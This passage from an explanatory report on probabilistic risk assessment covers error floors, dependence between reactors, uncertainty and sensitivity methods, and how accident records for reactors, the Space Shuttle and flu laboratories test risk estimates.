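A floor can also hide what contributes most to the risk. An accident that the crew has two chances to stop may get the same value as one with five chances, so managers cannot see where better training would help most. Adding values set by the floor can also count one cause several times. Suppose two combinations of errors are both set to the minimum of 10⁻⁵ to allow for the supervisor having a heart attack. The model adds them to get 2 × 10⁻⁵, although a single heart attack, with a probability of 10⁻⁵, would cause both. With hundreds of combinations, the total could be far too high.

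Grobbelaar and colleagues think a floor is generally unnecessary once analysts have examined dependence in detail. This seems too confident, since even a detailed analysis covers only the factors in the method, and the floor is meant to account for the rest. Presley and colleagues propose a compromise in which analysts leave the floor out of their best estimate, then add it to see whether the decision changes. If it does, they would study the accidents responsible for the change and explain why the low figures are or are not believable.

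In 2025 EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, published a method that makes the shared causes explicit. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts look for a specific reason why a group of actions might all fail, such as a crew not realising in time that the seals on the reactor's main pumps need protecting. They write a short account of how this would happen and add the mechanism to the fault tree as an event, much like a common-cause failure. The floor stays in the model as a separate event that can make almost any of the crew's actions fail once the accident has begun. Because it is a single event, the model should count it only once, and analysts can see how much it adds to the total.

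This approach deals with the complaint about hidden contributors better than the one about arbitrary numbers. For a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem, the method recommends a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ if there is more than an hour to recover, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ if there is less. Thornsbury and colleagues base the first figure on a value of 10⁻⁵ from older EPRI guidance, which they raised because it is so uncertain, so the new numbers come partly from the old floor. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but wanted more documentation of its technical basis.

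### From two pumps to two reactors

Analysts can also allow for too much dependence. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four exercises, including the Joint Research Centre's exercise on human error and another on common-cause failures. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the latter, in which ten teams had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures in a backup system that supplies water to the steam generators of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainties and eventually agree on standard procedures.

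A contractor's report on the same exercise, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), concluded that the right method depends on the purpose of the analysis and the data available. It also warned of two types of error that analysts can make when they apply data from one system to another with a different number of backups, both of which lead to "extremely pessimistic" results. The beta factor is similarly pessimistic for large groups.

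The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recently found a related problem in its own models, some of which applied the common-cause figures for equipment within one reactor to similar equipment in neighboring reactors at the same site. In a preliminary review, only about a tenth of the 341 recorded failures involved similar components in different reactors, so the models had overestimated the link between reactors, in some cases perhaps significantly. Until further research provides better figures, analysts are to multiply those used across reactors by 0.1. The correction is rough because the database records failures one reactor at a time, and reviewers have to infer any connection by comparing reports.

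Most assessments cover one reactor at a time, which avoids the issue. That became harder to defend after 2011, when three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted down following a single earthquake and tsunami. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, by Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, reports results for an American site with two nearly identical reactors. The estimated frequency of core damage is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ a year for one reactor, or once in 8,000 years. For an accident that damages both cores, it is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in about 77,000 years.

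If the reactors were independent, both would suffer core damage in the same year only about once in 64 million years. Allowing for dependence makes a double accident more than 800 times as likely. It also makes an accident at one or both reactors slightly less likely, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year instead of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, because accidents at the two reactors coincide more often. Someone who added the two reactors' risks would get nearly the right number of accidents but would miss the double accidents, which are the worst.

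To get these figures, Cooper and Kuritzky considered events that could affect both reactors, such as earthquakes and power cuts. They then gave each combination of failures a "coupling factor", c, for how strongly the two reactors are linked. If P is the chance that such an event damages one reactor's core, then once that core is damaged, the chance that the second is damaged too is roughly c + (1 − c)P. This is the same formula as THERP's, with reactors in place of human errors. Suppose a power cut hits both reactors once in 100 years and P is 0.001. Without coupling, it would damage both cores once in 100 million years. With c = 0.2, the value used for most common-cause failures, it would damage both about once in 500,000 years.

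Some factors were as high as 1, including those for very large groups of components and for some operator actions, such as restoring outside power. Most earthquake damage was also treated as fully shared, and in the strongest earthquakes, any accident that damages one core damages both. Earthquakes account for 53% of the double accidents, followed by loss of cooling water from the service water system (25%), loss of outside power (14%), wind (6%) and fire (2%).

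The team had little data on the coupling factors, so it chose values it considered cautious. Its simplified method also tends to overstate the chance of a double accident, and the main results describe the site as it was in 2012, before the industry added portable emergency equipment. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out accidents during shutdown. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but only very large errors could bring it down to one in 64 million years.

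The two reactors have separate control rooms, although the crews share training and procedures. Some new designs would link reactors much more closely by having the same staff run several of them. Hamza describes a proposal by the company NuScale for three operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one room. If one reactor developed a fault, they would have to deal with it while keeping the other eleven running safely, and an earthquake could require them to act on all twelve at once. Hamza found almost no work on how to estimate dependence between human errors in such a control room.

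## Sensitivity, uncertainty ranges and accumulated optimism

If a risk calculation multiplies four inputs that are each ten times too low, the result is 10,000 times too low. Ten inputs that are each half what they should be make the result about 1,000 times too low, and few reviewers would object to a factor of two in any one of them.

Errors build up this much only when they are all in the same direction. If each of the four inputs is independently as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors cancel out three times in eight, leave the product wrong by a factor of 100 half the time, and leave it wrong by a factor of 10,000 one time in eight. In *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*, Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms "noise" for scatter between judgements and "bias" for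 a shared tendency to err in the same direction. A comparison exercise can measure noise, but it can't reveal a bias that every team shares.

### Why conservative inputs do not guarantee a conservative result

A risk estimate can be optimistic even when every input is pessimistic. Analysts often defend an estimate by saying that they chose a conservative, or pessimistic, value for each input. This is sometimes wrong, as with several of the Kansas inputs.

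Suppose a cautious analyst doubles all three failure probabilities in the tank example, from 0.01 to 0.02. The estimated spill frequency rises eightfold, from one in 100,000 years to one in 12,500. But the alarm and the valve share a sensor, and accounting for this with the original probabilities gives one spill in 2,000 years. The cautious estimate is about six times too low because doubling the probabilities doesn't correct the model's assumption that the alarm and the valve fail independently.

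Reactor engineers made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Before probabilistic risk assessment, they judged designs against a "maximum credible accident". Smith and colleagues describe the assumptions: the largest cooling pipe breaks clean through, a safety component also fails, the automatic systems respond as late as the rules allow, and the weather is at a specified extreme. If the calculations showed only minor core damage, the engineers considered the plant safe. They assumed that a design able to survive this accident would survive any milder one. But their conservative inputs described a different accident from the one that melted the core at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, which began with a much milder event.

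Pessimism can also build up until the result is far too high. Suppose four independent inputs each have a median (the value the input is equally likely to be above or below) and a 95th percentile (the value the analyst is 95% sure it is below) that is ten times the median. Multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives 10,000 times the product of the medians. If the inputs are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, the product's own 95th percentile is only 100 times its median. The true value has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching the 10,000-fold figure.

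Analysts rarely apply this kind of caution evenly. In the Kansas update, pessimistic assumptions about earthquakes and optimistic ones about staff led to the wrong ranking of causes. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study also contained errors in both directions. Smith and colleagues note that it gave operators less credit for recovering from mistakes than analysts do now, but largely left out external events, accidents during shutdown and leaking pump seals. Current estimates for accidents that start inside the plant are similar to the study's, partly because analysts have become less conservative while adding causes that the study missed. That is a good result for a pioneering study, but analysts can't rely on errors cancelling out in other studies.

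### Changing one assumption, several, or all of them

In the simplest sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input, recalculates, and resets it before changing the next. This is quick and easy to follow, but it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. The tank's automatic valve has a 0.01 chance of failing, of which 0.001 comes from a power cut (probability 0.01) while the battery is flat (probability 0.1). Making power cuts ten times more likely raises the total to 0.019, which is less than double, and so does assuming that the battery is always flat. Making both changes together raises it to 0.109, almost eleven times the original value.

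Changing several inputs together finds such combinations, but the analyst has to choose them, and the result doesn't show how plausible each one is. Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing every input from its distribution thousands of times. The table shows the results of each approach for the tank, assuming that the three safeguards are independent and that each one's failure probability has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.01 and a 95th percentile of 0.1.

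| Test | Estimated spills |
|---|---|
| All three safeguards at 0.01 | once in 100,000 years |
| One safeguard raised to 0.1 | once in 10,000 years |
| Two raised to 0.1 | once in 1,000 years |
| All three raised to 0.1 | once in 100 years |
| Monte Carlo, median | once in 100,000 years |
| Monte Carlo, mean | once in about 5,300 years |
| Monte Carlo, 95th percentile | once in about 1,900 years |

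In the simulation, the estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong by a factor of more than 50, while the first two rows alone suggest it could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the three inputs came from one source and were all wrong together, the 95th percentile would be once in 100 years, the same result as raising all three by hand.

Monte Carlo simulation covers only the uncertainties the analyst has expressed as distributions. More draws will not reveal the shared sensor, so analysts still need to change the model's structure by hand and run it again. Smith and colleagues also warn that when an input is extremely uncertain, such as the likelihood of a terrorist attack, a slight change in its assumed value can reverse the recommended decision.

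According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), a careful sensitivity analysis might have kept the updated risk assessment for the Kansas laboratory usable even if the laboratory later departed from its plans. Without one, nobody could tell whether the estimate would still apply after a budget cut or a change in procedure.

The update mentioned 1,000 runs, which the committee took to be Monte Carlo runs. The committee said that moderately complex models typically need more than 1,000, or even 10,000, before the output settles. In the tank example, the standard error of the mean is about 60% after 1,000 runs and 19% after 10,000, because a few very high draws contribute much of the average. These errors are small compared with a thousandfold gap between two assessments, but extra runs would have taken almost no effort.

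### Median, mean and the Kansas weighting

The simulation gives the tank a median spill frequency of one in 100,000 years and a mean of one in 5,300. The mean is better for predicting harm. Suppose a country has 1,000 such tanks, and their true spill frequencies follow the analyst's distribution. Someone who used the median would expect one spill a century nationwide, but there would be about one every five years, mostly from the few tanks with the highest spill frequencies.

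The gap between the two grows quickly with uncertainty. For a lognormal input whose 95th percentile is k times its median,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(k)/1.645.

The mean is about 2.7 times the median when k is 10, and about 50 times the median when k is 100. Two teams that agree completely about the evidence could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 50 if one reports the median and the other reports the mean.

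The mean also has a weakness, because when k is 100, about 88% of it comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where there is usually the least evidence. Changing the assumed shape of that tail could move the mean a lot without affecting the median. It seems best to report both and say which one the decision relies on.

Calculating a facility's lifetime risk from the mean yearly frequency slightly overstates it. If the tank is equally likely to spill once in 100 years or once in 100,000, the mean frequency implies an 18% chance of a spill over forty years. Averaging the two forty-year probabilities, 33% and 0.04%, gives the correct figure of 17%.

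The Kansas analysts used a weighted average instead of the median or the true mean. For the amount of virus available to escape, and for some other inputs, they made separate calculations with the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile, then added the results with weights of 5%, 90% and 5%. The National Research Council called this "a purely ad hoc procedure" and said it was inconsistent with the mathematics of probability.

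The method treats the top 5% of the input's values as equal to the 95th percentile, although all of them are above it. When k is 10, those values average about 21 times the median, not 10 times. The method also treats the middle 90% of values as equal to the median, although they average about 1.8 times the median. The weights still look reasonable because they add up to 100% and match the percentile labels. This table shows the effect of using them on a single lognormal input with a median of 1.

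| 95th percentile | Kansas weighting | True mean | Weighting too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 50 | 8.5 |

Three values can be enough if the weights are better. When k is 10, weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5% would give 2.5, close to the true mean.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose four independent inputs each have a k of 10. The true mean of their product is then about 50 times the product of their medians. If the analyst weights each input separately and then multiplies, the result is 3.9 times the product of the medians, which is 13 times too low. If the analyst instead calculates the product with all four inputs low, then all at the median, then all high, and weights those three results, the answer is about 500 times the product of the medians, which is ten times too high. The same rule can therefore give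 answers more than 100 times apart, depending on whether the analyst applies it before or after multiplying.

The committee did not estimate how much the weighting changed the Kansas result. For inputs with moderate ranges, the weighting probably explains little of the gap between 70% and 0.11%. The committee suggested instead that analysts sample each input from its whole distribution, if they knew it, which would also have allowed a rigorous sensitivity analysis.

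### Error ranges narrower than the disagreement

An uncertainty range should show how far wrong an estimate might be. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early European comparison exercise on system reliability in which the teams' own error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between their estimates. A reader who saw only one team's range would therefore have been too confident in its estimate.

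This is probably because each range covered only the uncertainty in the failure rates within one team's model, not the modelling choices on which teams tend to disagree.

Suppose three teams estimate an accident frequency at 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ a year, and each is 90% sure that its estimate is right to within a factor of three. The highest value in each team's range is nine times the lowest, and the three ranges do not overlap, so at least two of them must miss the true value. A reader who trusts the teams equally should have a 90% range from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻³, in which the highest value is 400 times the lowest. Even this range may be too narrow if the teams took their failure rates from the same handbooks.

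The Kansas update had a more basic problem, because its final results included only the uncertainty from chance variation ("stochastic variability"). The National Research Council found no comprehensive treatment of uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and said the incomplete analysis led to "a false sense of precision".

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a well-calculated range depends on the reasoning behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that this limits how small a believable risk estimate can be. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the assessment's argument is sound. The paper's reasoning has four premises.

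1. An assessment gives the probability of the accident on the assumption that its argument is sound, P(X given A). Readers want to know P(X).
2. The accident could also happen if the argument is unsound, so P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).
3. The chance that the argument is unsound, P(not A), is not extremely small.
4. If the argument is unsound, the accident is not practically impossible.

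It follows that P(X) is at least P(X given not A) × P(not A), however low the published estimate is.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a critical flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the report is flawed. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

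The second premise is a rule of probability, and the first is hard to dispute. The argument therefore depends on the other two.

#### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often papers contain serious errors. Cokol, Iossifov and others found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but estimated that the rate would be 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. For arithmetic errors, they use hospital records, in which about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. They assume that risk analysts are more careful than this, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

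These comparisons are loose because biomedical papers are not risk assessments, and an error can justify a retraction without changing the answer to a regulator's question. García-Berthou and Alcaraz found that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, but mostly because of rounding and copying.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw in three parts: the chance that the background theory is inadequate, that the model applies it badly, and that the calculation contains a mistake. Their example of a bad model is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers understood the physics but left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

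An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably far too low for hazardous facilities. If there was a mistake about the truck's tank in the ASSURANCE rerun, that alone would be one error in 66 estimates, and reviewers found serious faults in both Kansas assessments. Neither case is a random sample, and Congress ordered the Kansas reviews because people already had doubts.

If the estimate is 0.11%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw could add at most 0.1 percentage points. But a 10% chance of a flaw, with a 10% chance of a release if there is one, would raise the estimate to 1.1%. Once reviewers have found serious flaws, P(not A) is close to 1, and the original 0.11% is a poor guide to the real risk.

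#### What if the argument is flawed?

The fourth premise is weaker because, as Ord and colleagues admit, there is often no good way to estimate P(X given not A). A flaw in a proof of safety mostly returns the reader to whatever was reasonable to believe beforehand, since the flaw is not evidence of danger. Past escapes give some basis for that earlier belief in the case of a livestock laboratory, but there may be almost no basis for one about a catastrophe that has never happened.

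One of their own examples illustrates the difficulty. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Dar, De Rujula and others put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the machine had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. But when they corrected for this, using a different analysis, they got a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original one.

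So the argument gives good reason to doubt very small estimates, such as one in a billion, but it is less useful for replacing them, because the revised figure of one in a million rests on two guesses.

#### Other objections

When a risk estimate is moderate, doubt about the argument behind it could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves very little room below it, so almost any alternative is higher.

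A more practical worry is that no assessment could ever be good enough, since any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. For instance, Giddings and Mangano's 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gives separate reasons for thinking the machine is safe, so if one fails, the others may still hold. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But arguments can be dependent, just as pumps can, since physicists who share a theory may well share its mistakes. If a flaw in the first argument raises the chance of a flaw in the second to 5%, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 20,000.

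*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and it makes the same objection to such figures. Anyone who accepts 10⁻⁴⁰ as the overall risk has to believe that an undetected flaw is almost impossible, or that it could make almost no difference to the risk.

Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks balance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone blocks an activity by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. It replies that this isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".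 For the same reason, the possibility of a flaw would do little to set a minimum for those estimates, and it could move an estimate of 10% up or down.

Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take published estimates at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise a hundredfold, to about one in ten million.

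They recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" argue that the activity is dangerous while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. They also suggest checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, for which there may be enough records to test it.

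## Whether accident records can settle the dispute

Suppose one team estimates that a facility will have an accident once in 40 years and another estimates once in 40,000 years. Decades of safe operation would provide little evidence about which team is right.

If accidents happen at random at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of none in n years is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when r × n reaches 3. At 95% confidence, n years without an accident therefore rule out only rates above

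r = 3/n.

Forty years of operation without an accident rule out only accident rates above 7.5% a year, or one accident in 13 years. Confirming a rate as low as one in a million years would take three million accident-free years of operation. A thousand identical facilities would need 3,000 years to accumulate that record.

Even fifty years without an outbreak at the Kansas laboratory would not settle the dispute over its risk. Such a record would be almost certain if the 2012 estimate is right, but would still have a 30% chance if the 2010 estimate is right, so it would favour the lower estimate by only about three to one. An outbreak in the first ten years would favour the higher estimate by about 1,000 to one. Accident records can therefore quickly show that an estimate is far too low, but they take a very long time to confirm that a low estimate is right.

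Researchers can get more years of operating experience by pooling records from similar facilities. They then have to decide which facilities are similar and what counts as an accident.

### Reactors

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that an American reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five. No commercial reactor's core had melted at the time. By 1978 the largest reactors had run for a combined total of only about 300 years, which ruled out rates above one core melt per 100 years of operation. That limit is 200 times the study's estimate, so the record was too short to test the estimate.

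After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the event trees and fault trees but could not tell whether the final probabilities were too high or too low, or how far the study's caution about operators made up for its poor treatment of common-cause failures. They were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They said a factor of five was too small but did not have time to calculate a better one.

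One of the reviewers' examples concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when a single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. Its analysts calculated 10⁻¹² by assuming that the rods fail independently, and 10⁻⁶ by assuming that one failure in 100 affects all three. They then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high, and the reviewers saw no good reason to prefer either method.

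Records were more useful for individual systems. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany showed that the emergency shutdown system did not work. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues reported a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000 per emergency, four to five times the study's estimate. One failure is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but it is evidence from real equipment.

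In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff to be wary of estimates "well below the values set by experience". Ten weeks later, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted. If the study's core-melt estimate was right, the chance of a melt in any 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%, so the accident was evidence against the estimate but did not disprove it.

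There have been more accidents since, and people disagree about how to count them. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry source, counts three significant accidents in over 18,500 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors gives five. CleanTechnica's *Nuclear Power Is Not Safe* (2019), an opinion piece, lists 11 meltdowns by adding to those five one in Scotland, two in France, one in Czechoslovakia and two more in the United States. The table applies each count to the same 18,500 reactor-years.

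| What counts | Number | Observed rate | 95% range | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,200 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 2,100 | 7% |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 1,600 | 0.3% |
| All listed meltdowns | 11 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 940 | 1 in 200 million |

The ranges and chances assume that the events are independent. The three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause, so the last two rows make the evidence look stronger than it is. But even if Fukushima is counted as one event alongside the other eight meltdowns, the chance of so many would still be less than one in a million.

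The choice of count changes the observed rate less than fourfold, which is small compared with the gaps between risk estimates. But it matters for the Reactor Safety Study's figure, which, as a worldwide average, is just about compatible with three accidents but not with 11. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is too low whichever count is used, because it would give even three accidents only a 0.1% chance. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter that uses the count of 11, finds that calculated frequencies of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 are 10 to 100 times lower than the observed rate.

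There are good reasons to leave out the six extra meltdowns when judging modern reactors. All six reactors were cooled by gas or liquid sodium, while those in the study were cooled by water, and the last of these meltdowns was in 1980. But anyone who leaves out a design's accidents also has to leave out its safe years, and the total of 18,500 includes years from gas-cooled reactors. Chernobyl's design was also very different from the American ones, but Fukushima is harder to leave out because its reactors were American-designed and of a type the study covered.

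But the study largely left out external events such as the Fukushima tsunami, so its total could be too low even if its estimate for accidents that start inside a plant was about right. This is an example of completeness uncertainty.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle record is much easier to interpret, because everyone agrees on the number of flights and losses. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

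NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or about one loss per 68 flights. The 95% range for the loss rate, from 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, is wide but still narrow enough to settle this dispute. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were right.

The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was already strong evidence against the managers' figure, which gave only a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss by then. Feynman published the engineers' figure after that loss, so hindsight may have influenced it. That is a reason to give the engineers less credit for foresight, but it does not make the managers' figure more plausible.

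NASA could infer little about the risk from the first 24 flights. By the 3/n rule, completing them without a loss ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used its PRA and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at various points in the programme. The estimates were roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end. With a 1 in 10 risk, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss is only 8%, so either NASA was lucky until 1986 or its retrospective estimate for the early flights is somewhat too high.

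The record cannot confirm the figure of 1 in 90 either. *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*, a news report from 2004, gives two losses in 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. The 22 flights after that were all safe, but they rule out only risks above about 1 in 7 per flight.

### Two estimates for flu laboratories

The largest disagreement concerns laboratories that study modified flu viruses. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. Scientists on opposite sides of the debate then estimated the chance that an accident in this research would start a pandemic.

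*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) uses past infections of laboratory workers to estimate the chance of a global outbreak. It takes the same record as Klotz and Sylvester, four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, which is about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Multiplying this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak gives 0.01% to 0.1% a year for each laboratory. The same calculation with a second set of records, three infections in 634,500 hours of work, gives 0.05% to 0.6% a year for each full-time worker.

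Only the first half of this calculation comes from accident records. The chance of a global outbreak comes from models of how flu spreads. Lipsitch and Inglesby said their estimate might be too high, because most of these laboratories take extra precautions, or too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include other kinds of laboratory.

Ron Fouchier, who does such research in Rotterdam, replied that they had ignored his laboratory's safeguards. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from the same records but multiplied by a factor for each safeguard. The table shows the upper end of his range.

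| Step | Multiply by | Result per worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| Infections with viruses (none in 70,000 worker-years, treated as fewer than one) | – | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Drugs after a suspected exposure | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance that an ordinary case would spread | 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
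| Quarantine | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

With ten workers, this is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or once in 33 billion years. The upper ends of the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 million. The different starting rates account for a factor of about 14, and the assumed effects of the safeguards and the virus's weaker spread account for a factor of nearly three million.

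#### The exchange

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed almost every step of Fouchier's calculation. He had counted only viral infections but divided by the laboratory-years of all laboratories, including those that study bacteria. He had also treated zero infections in n laboratory-years as a rate below 1/n, when the 95% upper limit is 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15% a year, almost the same as the 0.2% he was trying to replace, so the absence of viral infections was hardly any evidence of a lower rate.

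They called the factor of 10 for better equipment and training "arbitrary", and thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. The recorded infection rate already included many workers who had received vaccines or prompt treatment, so reducing it again for these measures counted their effect twice.

Their most important objection is that the safeguards are not independent. Drugs and quarantine both require someone to notice the exposure, so both fail if nobody does. Suppose workers miss one infection in ten until it has begun to spread. Drugs and quarantine could then reduce the risk of an outbreak at most tenfold, however well they work on the other nine. All the laboratory's safeguards can also fail at once if someone sends out live material believing it is harmless. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three recent incidents at the Centers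 for Disease Control and Prevention in which dangerous material left its high-containment laboratory by mistake.

Fouchier had called his figures conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby called his assumptions "anticonservative". They noted that his rate before accounting for vaccines and drugs, one infection in 700,000 worker-years, was far below the estimated rate for any category of laboratory. Klotz (2015) compared Fouchier's final infection rate for the whole laboratory, one in a million per year, with an official rate about 2,000 times higher. In a second reply, Fouchier (2015) agreed that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, and that vaccines were not available for some strains.

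Fouchier was right that a laboratory with better safeguards should get a lower estimate, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this in principle. But his final probability, one in 33 billion, requires far more confidence in each factor than the evidence supports. Even a small chance that his argument is wrong would outweigh a probability that low.

#### Later evidence

Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of these experiments had caused no recorded infections. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 laboratories were doing this kind of work in 2017. Even if all 14 had worked for ten years without an infection, those 140 laboratory-years would rule out only infection rates above about 2% a year per laboratory, ten times the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used. A single infection would be much more informative, because by Fouchier's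 figure the chance of one in that time is only about 1 in 7,000.

Official reports since then are reassuring but hard to interpret. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, of which 11 led to infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. A government summary quoted by the campaign group Judicial Watch lists 219 reports and no illnesses in 2019, and the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees this work, lists 215 reports and one illness in 2023. The share of reports that led to infections fell from 1.7% in the earlier period to 0.2% in the two later years combined. Better safety could explain this, but so could laboratories reporting more minor incidents, since the number of reports a year more than doubled. Infections per year also fell, from 1.6 to 0.5,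 but two years are too few to rule out chance.

None of these 12 infections spread to anyone else. By the same statistical reasoning, the chance of an infection spreading could still be as high as about 22%, and many of the pathogens do not spread easily between people anyway. Infections have spread from laboratories elsewhere, including SARS in 2003 and 2004.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from this kind of research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. That range covers all American laboratories, so the risk for each is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range suggests. The assessment is still much closer to their estimate than to Fouchier's, but it also comes from a model rather than an observed accident rate. After completing it, two of the firm's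 staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for more basic research on laboratory accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

### Are the estimates usually too low?

The lowest estimates have matched accident records worst. The Shuttle managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than 1,000, and a core-damage rate of 1 in 100,000 does not fit the worldwide record. Fouchier's final figure is untested, but the infection rate used to calculate it is far lower than any on record.

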